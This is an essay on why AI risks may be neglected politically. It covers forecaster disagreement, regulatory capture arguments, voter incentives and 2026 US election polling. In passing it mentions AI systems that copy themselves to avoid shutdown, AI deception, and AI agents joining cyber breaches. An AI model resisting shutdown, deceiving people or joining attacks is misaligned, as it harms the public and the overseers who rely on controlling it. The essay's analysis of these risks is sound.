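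Sincere forecasts can still be badly wrong. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviews two earlier surveys of AI researchers. In 2022, the researchers expected AI to be able to write simple Python programs by about 2027. A year later, when AI could perhaps already do this, they moved the date up only to 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that both groups had also underestimated progress on three standard tests of AI. These mistakes are a reason to distrust confident claims that advanced AI is far away. They are weaker evidence about danger, because a forecaster can underestimate how capable AI will become and still be right that people will control it.

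### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023, the institute brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI and asked them to work out why. Half were sceptics and half were worried about the risk. The foundation Open Philanthropy paid for the project, and its staff, along with members of the effective altruism community, recommended the worried participants. Over eight weeks, the two groups read background material, debated online and by video call, and made forecasts. The institute published the findings in 2024 and summarises them in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* (Forecasting Research Institute). A peer-reviewed account followed in *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025).

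| | Sceptics | Worried group |
|---|---|---|
| Members | Nine superforecasters and two domain experts | Eleven domain experts |
| Median time spent | 80 hours | 31 hours |
| Chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same chance, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Chance of AI that outperforms humans in over 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
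| Chance that AI does severe harm to humanity within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year when AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

The figures are medians. Even the small changes were not all due to the debate, since many participants gave other reasons for changing their minds. Misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap, because each group could summarise the other's arguments well.

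The two groups agreed that very capable AI was coming this century. They disagreed about how long it would take AI to go far beyond human abilities, how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. The sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, and the worried participants from the fact that more intelligent species, such as humans, have often driven less intelligent ones to extinction. The worried participants also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, which the sceptics tended to distrust.

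Participants then searched for "cruxes", questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their forecasts the most. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. Based on the participants' own forecasts, learning the answer would, on average, narrow the 22.7-point gap between a typical sceptic and a typical worried participant by only 1.2 points.

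Events since 2023 have matched the worried group's expectations about the speed of AI progress better than the sceptics', but the Forecasting Research Institute found that progress in many AI capabilities was a weak crux of their disagreement, because both groups already expected powerful AI. Worried forecasters have also revised their estimates in both directions. According to FutureSearch, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland pushed back their dates for AGI during 2025 and brought them forward again in early 2026.

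The sceptics had said that real demonstrations of dangerous behaviour would persuade them more than theory. Some such evidence now exists, but people interpret it through the views they already hold. Worried researchers see deception by AI systems as an early sign of losing control, while Narayanan and Kapoor see it as a fault that developers can find and fix. The 2026 panel suggests that superforecasters are at least as inclined as experts to expect serious harm from AI. But its question asked about harm much less severe than existential catastrophe, so it can't show whether the old gap between the two groups has closed.

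### Whether the doubt is sincere

The collaboration is good evidence that people can doubt the gravest AI risks without a motive to do so. A commenter on the institute's summary pointed out that superforecasters would lose little by admitting that the risk was 2 or 3 per cent. The superforecasters also studied the question for longer than the worried participants and still ended close to where they began. *Introducing LEAP* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025), which describes the institute's larger panel, reported no systematic differences between the beliefs of computer scientists, economists, policy professionals and industry employees. If salaries determined beliefs, the industry group should have stood out. But the panel's forecasts were mainly about the progress and effects of AI, so they only indirectly test whether industry employees play down its dangers.

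The sceptics and the worried group could both have reasoned well and still failed to converge, because they plainly started from different beliefs. The mathematician Robert Aumann proved that perfectly rational people with the same starting beliefs cannot disagree once their conclusions are common knowledge among them, but *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* explains that it is doubtful real people share the same starting beliefs. Stubbornness is also common in other sciences. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34 per cent of the researchers who described their own joint projects with opponents reported that someone had changed their beliefs, 24 per cent reported no change, and 41 per cent said it was complicated.

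People with little money at stake can still be influenced by their peers or by what they want to be true. For both groups in the 2023 project, one of the most informative questions was whether their own peers would change their minds. A participant may follow her peers because they are well informed, or because disagreeing with them is uncomfortable. The Forecasting Research Institute itself suggests motivated reasoning as a possible reason the debate changed so little. Wishful thinking could also help an argument spread, whether or not the argument is sound. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a critical reply from 2026, attributes the lasting popularity of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay mainly to people wanting it to be true, and the reply's author admits to the same wish. Even Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, who classify sceptics' arguments by the mistakes they see in them, write that they cannot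 in good faith judge whether a sceptic has an ulterior motive.

The larger problem with this view is that forecasters and professors do not decide what governments and companies do. Their doubts show that a minister could sincerely think AI legislation premature, but not that any particular minister does. A minister whose donors dislike regulation can repeat Narayanan and Kapoor's arguments without having weighed them. Honest doubt also cannot explain why leaders who publicly call the risk grave still do little about it.

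## The view that warnings and regulation serve private interests too

The financial motive that can lead a company to play down a risk can also lead it to exaggerate one. For example, a developer that persuades a government to require expensive safety work may gain more from rivals being unable to afford it than it loses by doing the work itself. A founder may sincerely believe that AI is dangerous under most people's control but fairly safe under his own, and this belief also benefits his business.

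### How an industry can profit from regulation

The economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that industries usually obtain regulation for themselves and that it operates mainly for their benefit. Only the state can force people to do things, and an industry can try to use that power. It could ask for cash, but new companies would then enter the industry to share the subsidy, so rules that keep them out are worth more. One of Stigler's examples is American trucking, where the number of licensed carriers fell even though freight grew enormously and more than 5,000 applications for licences arrived every year.

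He also tested the theory on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks were taking freight from the railways. Limits were stricter where few farmers owned trucks, and where railways carried freight over short distances, on which trucks competed best. They were also stricter where fewer roads had a good surface. Together, these factors explained about half of the variation between states in the limits for four-wheeled trucks. But heavy trucks damage poor roads, so some of those limits probably protected the public as well. The limits in Texas and Louisiana more clearly protected the railways. A truck that served only one railway station could carry 14,000 pounds, but a truck that served two or more, and so competed with the railway, could carry only 7,000.

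According to a retrospective in ProMarket, Stigler "overclaims" when he presents this as the general rule. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) describes the economist Sam Peltzman's milder view that rules can improve health or safety on balance and still favour large firms. American drug companies have to prove that new medicines are safe and effective, which an established company can afford much more easily than a small one, but few people would conclude that companies should sell untested medicines. Similarly, an AI rule that helps an incumbent counts as regulatory capture only if it also leaves the public worse off.

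### Bootleggers and Baptists

Rules that enrich an industry still need public support, and in 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle explained how they can get it from people with moral motives. His example in *Bootleggers and Baptists* is the laws that close American bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists campaign for these laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, support them because they shut down the competition. While reviewing proposed regulations for the government in the 1970s, Yandle had been surprised to find that companies sometimes feared he would get rid of a costly rule. He later called his theory "perhaps novel but crude" in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*.

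The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen applied the idea of Baptists and bootleggers to AI in a June 2023 essay. In his version, the Baptists sincerely believe that AI threatens humanity. The bootleggers are companies that would make more money if regulation created a "cartel of government-blessed AI vendors" (quoted in Fudzilla, 2023), protected from start-ups and open-source competitors.

Andreessen could point to a real proposal, because three weeks earlier OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had called for a government agency to license AI companies. *Regulating Chatbot Output via Inter-Informational Competition* (2024) argues that licensing would shut out many newcomers and further entrench the companies already in the market. Altman said that he too opposed regulatory capture, and Fortune (2023) notes that he recommended licences only for systems above a certain level of capability.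 Small companies with less capable models would not need a licence under that proposal, but a newcomer that hoped to catch up with OpenAI would.

The analogy does not show that the Baptists are wrong, since alcohol does the same harm whether or not bootleggers profit from a ban. The pattern also isn't limited to people who want more rules. *Bootleggers & Baptists* (2018) finds it under several American administrations, including one that was cutting regulation. Andreessen's own firm, a16z, invests in start-ups that would gain from lighter rules. In *The Precautionary Empire*, the firm accuses advocacy groups of helping to entrench incumbents and says this is why it built its own political programme.

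### Sacks against Anthropic

The most prominent accusation came in October 2025 from David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's AI adviser. He claimed that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy" and was mainly to blame for a "state regulatory frenzy" that hurt start-ups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Sacks repeated the charge in August 2026. According to Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026), he thinks Anthropic uses fear to win strict rules that only it could easily meet, which would eliminate competition from start-ups and open-source models.

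The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"* reports that Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas. Amodei, its chief executive, pointed to Anthropic's support for SB 53, a Californian bill that required the largest developers to publish their safety protocols. The bill exempted companies with annual revenue below $500 million, and Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption. Amodei added that start-ups are among Anthropic's most important customers, so harming them would make no sense.

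The exemption is good evidence against the claim that Anthropic backed SB 53 to crush start-ups. It isn't conclusive, because a start-up that grew large enough to threaten Anthropic would eventually have to comply. Amodei told KQED, in *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*, that the company did not want to stifle competition "or even just be accused" of it, so the exemption served its reputation too.

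A commercial motive aimed at Anthropic's large rivals is more plausible. Anthropic already published a safety framework, so a legal duty to publish one would add little to its work, while a less prepared rival would have to catch up. But someone who cared only about safety would also want careless companies to copy careful ones. Other parts of the bill are harder to explain as a commercial strategy. According to Senator Scott Wiener's office, the bill protected whistleblowers at the leading developers and set up a public computing cluster for start-ups and researchers.

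Public fear of AI can also hurt Anthropic. Fortune reports another critic's complaint that Amodei has fuelled the public's negative view of AI, which has contributed to opposition to new data centres and may be making business harder for AI companies. Anthropic needs data centres as much as its rivals do. Both complaints could still be true if the whole industry shares the damage while Anthropic keeps most of the benefit, but Sacks's theory requires Anthropic to gain more than it loses.

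### Do large developers ask for strict rules?

On the simple version of the charge, large developers should favour licensing and small ones should oppose it. Altman's 2023 proposal fits this pattern, but the fight over SB 1047, the California AI safety bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, does not. The bill would have imposed documentation and review requirements on the largest companies for a narrow class of advanced models. AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* describes how large parts of the tech industry fought it. Anthropic gave it only qualified support, after amendments that the company had helped to shape. THE Journal's *Anthropic Offers Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024) quotes Amodei's view that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", although he was not certain.

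Two large American AI developers that began as start-ups took different positions on regulation in 2025. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, which exempted most start-ups. OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, wrote to Newsom in August to urge him against rules that might drive AI start-ups out of California. *Anthropic Backs California's AI Safety Bill SB 53, Breaking with Tech Opposition* reports that the letter did not name SB 53, and that Miles Brundage, who once led policy research at OpenAI, called it misleading about the bill.

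*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) argues against a central AI regulator, but concedes that in recent decades technology companies have rarely lobbied for rules to keep out competitors.

On the other side, a16z claims to speak for start-ups, and its position fits the prediction. *The Little Tech Agenda for AI*, published by a16z, calls for governments to regulate harmful uses of AI but not the development of models. This is only indirect evidence of what small developers want, since a16z is an investor with its own stake. Whether the policy would make anyone safer is also debatable. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a developer that builds a general-purpose system and specialists that adapt it for particular uses. In the model, a weak safety standard for the specialists alone can make the product less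 safe than no standard at all, while suitable standards for both the developer and the specialists improve safety and performance. Real companies may behave differently, but the result is a reason not to assume that regulating only uses is harmless.

Someone could defend the charge by saying that each company favours whichever rules cost its rivals more than itself. This would explain the split between OpenAI and Anthropic, but it would also explain almost any other pattern of positions, so the split is little evidence for it. A large developer lobbying for expensive licences for every competitor, with little benefit to safety, would be much better evidence than one backing a disclosure rule for itself and other large developers.

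### Safety work as a substitute for law

Andreessen and Sacks think safety talk leads to too much regulation. In *Anti-Regulatory AI*, Yew and Judge (2025) worry instead that companies use safety technology to keep binding rules away. They build on the legal scholar Tim Wu's account of how the makers of file-sharing programs designed their software to get around copyright law. A technology can both protect people and save a company legal costs. For example, when a messaging service encrypts messages so that even the company can't read them, users gain privacy and the company avoids costly government demands to hand the messages over.

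Yew and Judge think tests of AI models can influence laws that legislators have yet to write. Developers describe these tests as scientific and rigorous in their safety frameworks, but when legislators propose binding rules, the same companies emphasise that the science is young. OpenAI asked the US government in 2023 to help the science mature, and Amodei told California in 2024 that its immaturity was a reason not to legislate "too prescriptively, too early". Developers then help to fund research on better tests, while voluntary promises continue to take the place of law. Yew and Judge compare this to credit rating agencies' dependence on fees from the banks whose bonds they rated.

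The companies' two claims can both be true, because a developer can replace a bad test in weeks, while a legislature may need years to replace a bad law. Amodei gave KQED a similar reason for his doubts about SB 1047. But if the tests are too unreliable to write into law, passing them is also a weak reason to release a model.

Yew and Judge acknowledge that the technologies may work as advertised, but their claims about cause and effect are less convincing. For example, Google asked the European Union to leave open-source software out of its AI Act, and the final law exempts it except for certain uses, such as high-risk ones. That is consistent with successful lobbying, but legislators may have had their own reasons for the exemption. It is even harder to show that companies developed safety tests to avoid regulation. Anthropic resisted detailed rules in 2024 and backed a disclosure law in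 2025, perhaps to head off something stricter, or perhaps because it believed the tests were not ready.

### Regulators have interests too

Regulation could make things worse even if everyone who called for it were sincere. Ball draws on public choice economics, which treats regulators as people with their own careers and budgets. He expects regulators to defer to AI companies, often without any corruption, because the companies know far more about the technology. He also worries about lobbying by lawyers, doctors, teachers and media companies, who could all lose work to AI. A single powerful regulator would give them one place to lobby for rules that slow AI down, such as a requirement that a licensed professional check its output.

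Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, sees a pattern that goes back to the printing press. People marvel at a new technology, then fear it, then pass laws that protect established companies and soon become outdated. He would rely mostly on general laws against fraud and injury, which courts can adapt to new cases. This may be good enough for everyday harms, but it is a poor answer to catastrophes because these laws mostly act after the injury, when the developer may be unable to pay damages.

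Short-sighted politicians could both neglect a distant danger and write a bad law after a scare, so distrust of government isn't by itself a reason for inaction. Ball accepts that some governance is necessary. He argues that if criminals used AI agents to commit 10,000 frauds in a day, a law that punished only misuse would leave the police to chase every case, while the developer would have little duty to prevent the frauds.

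Ball proposes that the government authorise several competing private bodies to certify that developers meet a high standard of care. Developers that chose to join would be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of the models. He credits the idea of competing regulators to *Regulatory Markets* (2023), by Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic's Jack Clark. In their version, companies would have to choose a regulator, and regulators would keep their licences only if they achieved outcomes set by the government.

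Competing regulators would have an incentive to be lenient because they would need developers' business, just as the rating agencies needed business from the banks. Ball includes safeguards against such a race to the bottom, but *Both eyes open* (2023), which studies markets of this kind, warns that some incentives would fail to attract good regulators and others would cause harm. Ball's version also removes some of the pressure that lawsuits put on developers to protect strangers. It would make people safer only if the private bodies required more care than developers would take under the threat of those lawsuits.

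## Whether voters reward leaders who leave AI risks alone

A president who believes that AI could cause a catastrophe may still neglect the risk if voters wouldn't reward her for reducing it. People who blame incentives for this neglect usually assume that voters wouldn't. The best evidence for that assumption comes from natural disasters, because researchers can compare what governments spent on them with how people then voted.

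### Votes for relief

Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, examined the five American presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They sorted federal disaster programmes into relief, such as payments to farmers who had lost their crops, and preparedness, such as flood control and planning for hurricanes. For each county outside Alaska, they added up each kind of spending over the three years before an election and compared the totals with the vote for the president's party.

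Flood-prone counties might vote differently from dry ones for reasons unrelated to disasters. Healy and Malhotra therefore compared each county with itself over time and controlled for anything that affected voters nationwide in a given election, such as a recession. They also controlled for disaster damage and the party's previous result in the county.

A study of US disaster spending found that relief won votes for the president's party. When relief in a county rose from $1 to $10 per person, the party gained about 0.77 percentage points there. The study estimated that winning one extra vote took about $27,000 of relief. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on the vote.

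Yet spending on preparedness saved far more than it cost. Raising it by 1 per cent over two election cycles cost about $6.7 million and reduced damage in the following cycle by 0.105 per cent, or about $49.4 million. Each dollar therefore saved about $7.37 in a single cycle. Preparations such as levees keep reducing damage in later cycles, but they wear out, and the money could have earned interest elsewhere. Healy and Malhotra assumed 4 per cent interest and 6 per cent wear a year, which come to about 17 and 26 per cent over four years. On those assumptions, the total future savings from each dollar spent are worth 7.37 ÷ (1.17 × 1.26 − 1) dollars today, or about $15.

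That figure is rough. The margin of error allows for savings from under $2 to about $13 in one cycle. The $15 is also an average for the projects the government chose, and the best project it turned down would probably have saved less. But the calculation counts only property and crops, so it leaves out any lives saved. Between 1985 and 2004, the government spent an average of $195 million a year on preparedness and $3.05 billion on relief.

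Healy and Malhotra also tested several explanations for the voters' behaviour. Voters ignored preparedness projects even when a president started and finished them within one term, so the difficulty of claiming credit is probably not the main reason. Large projects won no more votes than small ones. Direct payments to individuals won votes, but relief for a whole community, such as clearing debris, did not. If the same is true of AI, politicians can expect little reward for audits and safety research, which protect everyone at once but give voters no money. Payments to workers who lose their jobs to AI should be much more popular.

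Voters were indifferent to preparedness, but this doesn't mean that they reward neglect itself. Healy and Malhotra also found no clear sign that voters punished presidents for the damage a disaster caused. A president who did not fund levees lost no votes for it at the next election, and could still hand out relief if the river flooded.

### Why reasonable voters might ignore preparedness

Voters don't have to be short-sighted to behave this way. In 2019, the political scientists Sean Gailmard and John Patty published a model in which voters know less than politicians about how likely a disaster is, and some politicians profit personally from prevention projects. Voters in this model treat prevention spending as a sign of corruption (Hartmann 2023, *Do Voters Prefer Relief over Preparedness?*).

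Suppose one mayor in ten is corrupt and always builds a levee, because a friend owns the construction company. An honest mayor builds one only if the river is dangerous, which is true in a fifth of towns. The residents can't judge the river for themselves. Out of 100 mayors, 10 corrupt ones and 18 honest ones will build, so a mayor who orders a levee has about a 36 per cent chance of being corrupt, up from 10 per cent before the order. Residents who want an honest mayor therefore have good reason to be wary of levees, even though most levees are useful. Flood relief arouses less suspicion because everyone can see the flood.

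Most voters can't judge how dangerous a new AI model is, and they have heard influential people accuse AI companies of wanting rules that would hurt their rivals. A senator who proposes licences for AI developers might therefore seem to be doing one of them a favour. Navigator Research's *Americans are Concerned by AI, But Still Use It* (2026) gives this some support. It reports that people think AI companies have too much influence on lawmakers and trust neither party to rein in AI.

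Hartmann tested voters' expectations in southern Malawi, where severe floods occur almost every year. In a face-to-face survey, participants chose between two imaginary candidates for parliament after a flood. He randomly varied what each candidate had done to prevent or relieve the damage, and whether it had worked. Participants rewarded relief efforts more than preparedness efforts, but when they knew preparedness had worked, they valued it about as much as effective relief. Hartmann concludes that voters care about prevention but expect it to fail. He found no evidence that corruption explained their pessimism, which counts against Gailmard and Patty's version of the argument, at least in Malawi.

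The participants made six such choices, and those who repeatedly saw preparedness succeed became more willing to reward it. This is more encouraging for flood policy than for AI catastrophes, because voters won't see a safeguard prevent several AI catastrophes. They could perhaps learn from smaller incidents, such as a cyberattack that a tested safeguard stopped.

Living through a disaster may not be enough to make voters favor preparing for the next one. In *Ready When the Big One Comes?*, Bechtel and Mannino (2021) asked 2,618 Americans to divide $100 million between disaster preparedness and relief. Respondents who had lived through a disaster or expected to be hit by one did not consistently put more into preparedness, but more patient respondents did.

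Bechtel and Mannino also described a dam that would reduce the damage from a flood by about $20 million, on a river that floods once every ten years. They told each respondent a randomly chosen cost of $2 million, $8 million or $14 million. Support depended on the price, and in general both Democrats and Republicans were more willing to back prevention when they learned that it was cheap and effective. These results are discouraging for people who expect a moderate AI disaster to turn voters toward prevention. Information about the cost and effectiveness of prevention might do more than a disaster, but nobody can yet say how much an AI safety law would reduce the chance of a catastrophe.

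Politicians may also misread voters. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* summarises research by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor, who found that voters want more money for both preparedness and relief. Legislators respond to what they think voters want, but they are still more willing to spend on relief. If they are wrong about their constituents, some of the neglect comes from a mistake about incentives, and correcting that mistake would reduce it.

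This doesn't contradict Healy and Malhotra. Someone can tell a pollster that the government should prepare for disasters without giving anything up, and may still choose a president because of the price of petrol.

### Concern about AI before the 2026 elections

Americans say they are worried about AI. *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (Los Angeles Times, October 2026) reported a survey by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC in which 64 per cent said AI was developing "too fast" and 8 per cent "too slow". About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China. The question about human control is the closest these polls come to measuring concern about a catastrophe. But respondents could call every goal important, so their answers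 don't show what they would give up for human control.

Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 66 per cent of respondents, and 61 per cent of Republicans, wanted more regulation of AI. The overall figure was already 60 per cent in December 2025, before AI became a big election issue.

AI's importance relative to other problems changed more. In 2024, data centers, the buildings full of computers that run AI systems, were hardly an electoral issue. Few people had even heard of them, according to the Associated Press' *Data center controversies have transformed midterms* (2026). Fortune (2025) took the results of several state elections in November 2025 as a sign that the issue had resonated, but had no exit polls to confirm it. In New Jersey, about six in ten voters called electricity costs a major problem,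 and according to Good Morning America (2025) they split roughly evenly between the two candidates for governor.

A month later, most people still weren't following the subject. Navigator Research's *Battleground Views On Utility Costs and Data Centers* (2026) reports that only 43 per cent of respondents to its December survey had heard at least something about data centers. *Most Americans know little about data centers, poll finds* (Aton, 2025) describes Navigator as a Democratic-aligned firm that focuses on testing political messages, so Navigator may choose questions that suit its clients.

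In March 2026, AI ranked 30th of 40 issues in Blue Rose Research's *Research on AI Data Centers, Costs, & Pollution* (2026), which had people choose among competing issues in answer to "Which of these issues do you believe is the most important facing America today?" AI was rising faster than any other issue Blue Rose Research tracked. By September, 16 per cent of Americans named AI as a priority for the government, according to Boudreau (2026), in *Chatbot Curious, Data Center Skeptical*, more than double the share in December but still far below the shares for the cost of living and jobs.

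Opinion about AI itself was less stable. Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump's Handling* (2026) reports that 42 per cent viewed AI favourably and 51 per cent unfavourably in September. By early October the split was 46 to 45. Opinion of AI therefore improved just before an election in which, according to some accounts, voters turned against it.

### What voters signalled in November 2026

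In an exit poll for the congressional elections of 3 November, 56 per cent of respondents called AI and data centers a "crucial or major factor" when they chose a candidate, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). If more than half of voters really chose their representatives partly because of AI, politicians could no longer expect to ignore it without risking votes.

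Other polls suggest a much smaller effect. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, cites an October poll by the New York Times and Siena in which fewer than 1 per cent of respondents called AI and data centers the most important issue in deciding their vote for Congress. It also cites a Gallup poll in which voters ranked AI and data centers 10th out of 11 issues. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) discusses an October NBC News poll in which 3 per cent considered AI data centers the most important issue facing the country.

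| What people told pollsters in 2026 | Month | Share |
|---|---|---|
| They want more regulation of AI | October | 66% |
| AI is developing too fast | October | 64% |
| AI and data centers were a crucial or major factor in their vote | November | 56% |
| AI should be a priority for the government | September | 16% |
| AI data centers are the country's most important issue | October | 3% |
| AI and data centers matter most in deciding their vote | October | Under 1% |

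These results are compatible because the polls asked different questions. A voter can call several issues major factors but can name only one as the most important. Even when voters could choose more than one issue, AI came last in several NBC exit polls, behind issues such as the cost of living and corruption, according to Cato. *Early exit polling shows very unhappy voters* (The Blaze, 2026) lists the top concerns in CNN's exit poll as the economy at 39 per cent, democracy at 32 and immigration at 14. Together with health care, foreign policy and crime, these add up to 100 per cent, and AI is not among them.

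Voters' views were clearer when they could decide about data centers directly. Reason counted 41 local ballot measures, mostly for bans, temporary halts or tighter zoning, and opponents of data centers won all but two. Crowell & Moring put the number of successful measures at more than 40. Cato points out that 21 of the successful measures were in Ohio and that some only required extra approval. Such votes are also most likely where opposition is already strong, so these results probably exaggerate opposition nationwide.

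But opposition extended beyond those places. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that large majorities of voters, including most Republicans, opposed a data center in their own community. In a May poll by RMG Research, 41 per cent of people chose a candidate who wanted to ban new data centers because of their energy and water use, and 42 per cent chose one who wanted to build them for the jobs and tax revenue (Napolitan News Service, 2026). Some voters may have changed their minds by November, but the May question also mentioned the benefits and didn't specify a data center in the voter's own community.

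It is harder to show that candidates gained by opposing AI. Reason notes that Democrats who featured data centers in their ads tended to do worse than those who didn't. It argues that nearly all candidates had turned against data centers, so opposing them no longer set a Democrat apart. Another possible explanation is that Democrats in difficult races were more willing to try the message. CBS News found that most data-center opponents voted for Democrats, but that the Republicans among them mostly stayed with their party.

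Issues other than data centers may also explain the result. CBS News (2026) called the election a referendum on President Trump and pointed to frustration about the economy. Trump had resisted slowing AI down, and 67 per cent of adults in the AP-NORC poll disapproved of how he handled AI. But 62 per cent of voters in CNN's exit poll disapproved of him in general. The five-point gap means little because the two polls sampled different groups. Much of the discontent about AI policy may have been discontent with Trump.

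### Data centers and catastrophes

The larger problem with using the exit poll to draw conclusions about catastrophic risk is that its question covered AI and data centers together. Voters who feared human extinction would have given the same answer as voters who feared higher electricity bills.

The neighbour was probably more typical. According to Reason, voters' main concern about data centers is electricity prices. The Salata Institute's *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* (2026) reports that people care more about how the buildings would affect life in their community. Neither concern is about catastrophe. Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* describes data centers as a "convenient proxy" for wider debates about the future, including inequality and billionaires' closeness to politicians. For some voters, those debates may have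 included the risk of losing control of AI.

On AI in general, rather than data centers, Cato reports that 58 per cent of voters in Ohio exit polls, 56 per cent in Texas and 55 per cent in Mississippi agreed that AI will hurt society. But someone who expects AI to destroy jobs or harm children's schooling would also agree, so these answers can't show how many people fear the most serious risks.

Voters' behaviour in 2026 mostly fits what Healy and Malhotra found about disasters. People reacted to data centers, which they could see and which imposed costs on them personally, and they did so after companies had begun building them. AI also became a higher priority for voters in a year when AI agents took part in several cyber breaches. The polls can't separate the effect of those breaches from the effects of the data centers or of politicians and company leaders talking about AI more.

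The fit isn't perfect, because support for more regulation was already at about 60 per cent in December 2025, and banning a building before anyone starts it is a kind of prevention. Voters seem able to support prevention when the harm is local and easy to picture. The harm from a model that might help someone make a virus is much harder to picture, and a politician who ignored that risk in 2026 had little to fear from most voters.

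All of these polls on AI are American, and opposition to data centers dominated the politics they measured. Where companies aren't building many data centers, voters may have had less reason to think about AI. The research on disasters also covers other countries. Hartmann describes a study of droughts in Brazil in which voters rewarded the president's party for both relief and preparedness, though relief had a larger and more reliable effect.

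### What Congress has promised and done

The November 2026 US elections gave Democrats at least a 259–173 majority in the House and a 56–44 majority in the Senate. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) tracks promises by incoming committee chairs to investigate AI companies, data centers and the White House's ties to the industry. The new Congress doesn't meet until January 2027, so as of December 2026 it had not passed any legislation.

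Some of the promises concern catastrophic risk. Crowell & Moring list a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would ban the release of superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a federal agency exists to protect the public. Representative Ted Lieu plans to push a bill that would require companies to be able to shut down their AI systems. Several newcomers also campaigned on AI. William Lawrence, who won a House seat in Michigan, campaigned mainly against local data centers and called for a pause on AI development. Abdul El-Sayed, the state's new senator, wants to ban both superintelligence and AI systems that design more capable successors. Their victories show that a Democrat could win with such positions in a very good year for Democrats, but not that the positions helped.

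The most developed proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which the Republican Jay Obernolte introduced in June 2026. It would require frontier developers to report incidents and submit to independent audits, and it would let the commerce secretary suspend work on a model that posed "an imminent catastrophic risk". Few voters ranked AI among their main concerns when Obernolte introduced the bill, months before the election, so electoral reward can't be the only reason legislators take up such risks. But introducing a bill commits its sponsor to very little. Lau and colleagues report that the Democrat Lori Trahan is now rewriting the act, partly to preserve stricter state laws, and that Obernolte hasn't agreed to the changes.

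The outgoing Congress has moved fastest on electricity. On 9 November, six days after the election, the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill that would change how the federal government issues permits and protect households from the energy costs of data centers. The bill still needed a final vote. In the House, more than two dozen members from both parties formed a caucus on AI safety and innovation, which plans to help write bills and advise Congress when AI systems malfunction.

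Any law would also need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto, and his administration prefers companies to regulate themselves. Hakeem Jeffries, the Democrat due to become speaker, had left open the possibility of a special House committee on AI. But according to Lau and colleagues, Semafor reported in November that some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against it because it would take over part of their jurisdiction. They would lose influence to such a committee no matter how worried their voters were about AI.

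## Whether industry influence has weakened AI rules

Most voters gave politicians little reason to act on the gravest AI risks in 2026. AI companies have far more at stake in AI rules than the average voter, and they have lobbied against many of them. Some of those rules have since become weaker, and others never passed. This doesn't yet show regulatory capture, which requires that industry influence caused an outcome against the public interest.

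*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) adapted this two-part test from research on other industries. Influence alone doesn't meet it. If a company's engineer shows a regulator that a proposed check for dangerous models wouldn't detect anything, and the regulator abandons the check, the company has influenced the rule but the public has lost nothing. Regulators need this kind of help because much of the expertise on AI is inside the companies.

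Both parts of the test are hard to prove. When Wei and colleagues asked experts what AI regulation should achieve, the answers included 14 goals. Nearly everyone wanted to prevent harm, but some also named innovation, competitiveness or legal certainty, so they could easily disagree about whether a weaker rule was bad for the public. Influence is hard to prove because lobbying is mostly private and politicians often have their own reasons for doing what companies want.

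### What researchers have measured

Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with experts from government, universities and civil society, mostly in the United States. They approached nobody who worked for a developer of general-purpose AI. Each interviewee saw a list of ways an industry can influence policy and said which mattered most for AI.

In 15 of the 17 interviews, experts mentioned agenda-setting, which means shaping what problems policymakers discuss and what solutions seem normal to them. For example, companies told officials that regulation would make the United States lose its race with China. They also published their own safety policies before legislators wrote any law, so those policies became the starting point for regulation. Direct lobbying came up in 13 interviews, influence over academics in 10, and control over what officials know about AI systems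 in nine. Only four experts considered donations and gifts an important channel of influence at the time.

Most interviewees did not think anyone had captured American AI policy yet, but they worried that it would happen, and mainly that it would lead to weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using regulation against their competitors, the kind of capture that Stigler described and that Andreessen and Sacks allege. One of the three thought regulatory barriers hardly mattered in a business where training a model could cost a billion dollars.

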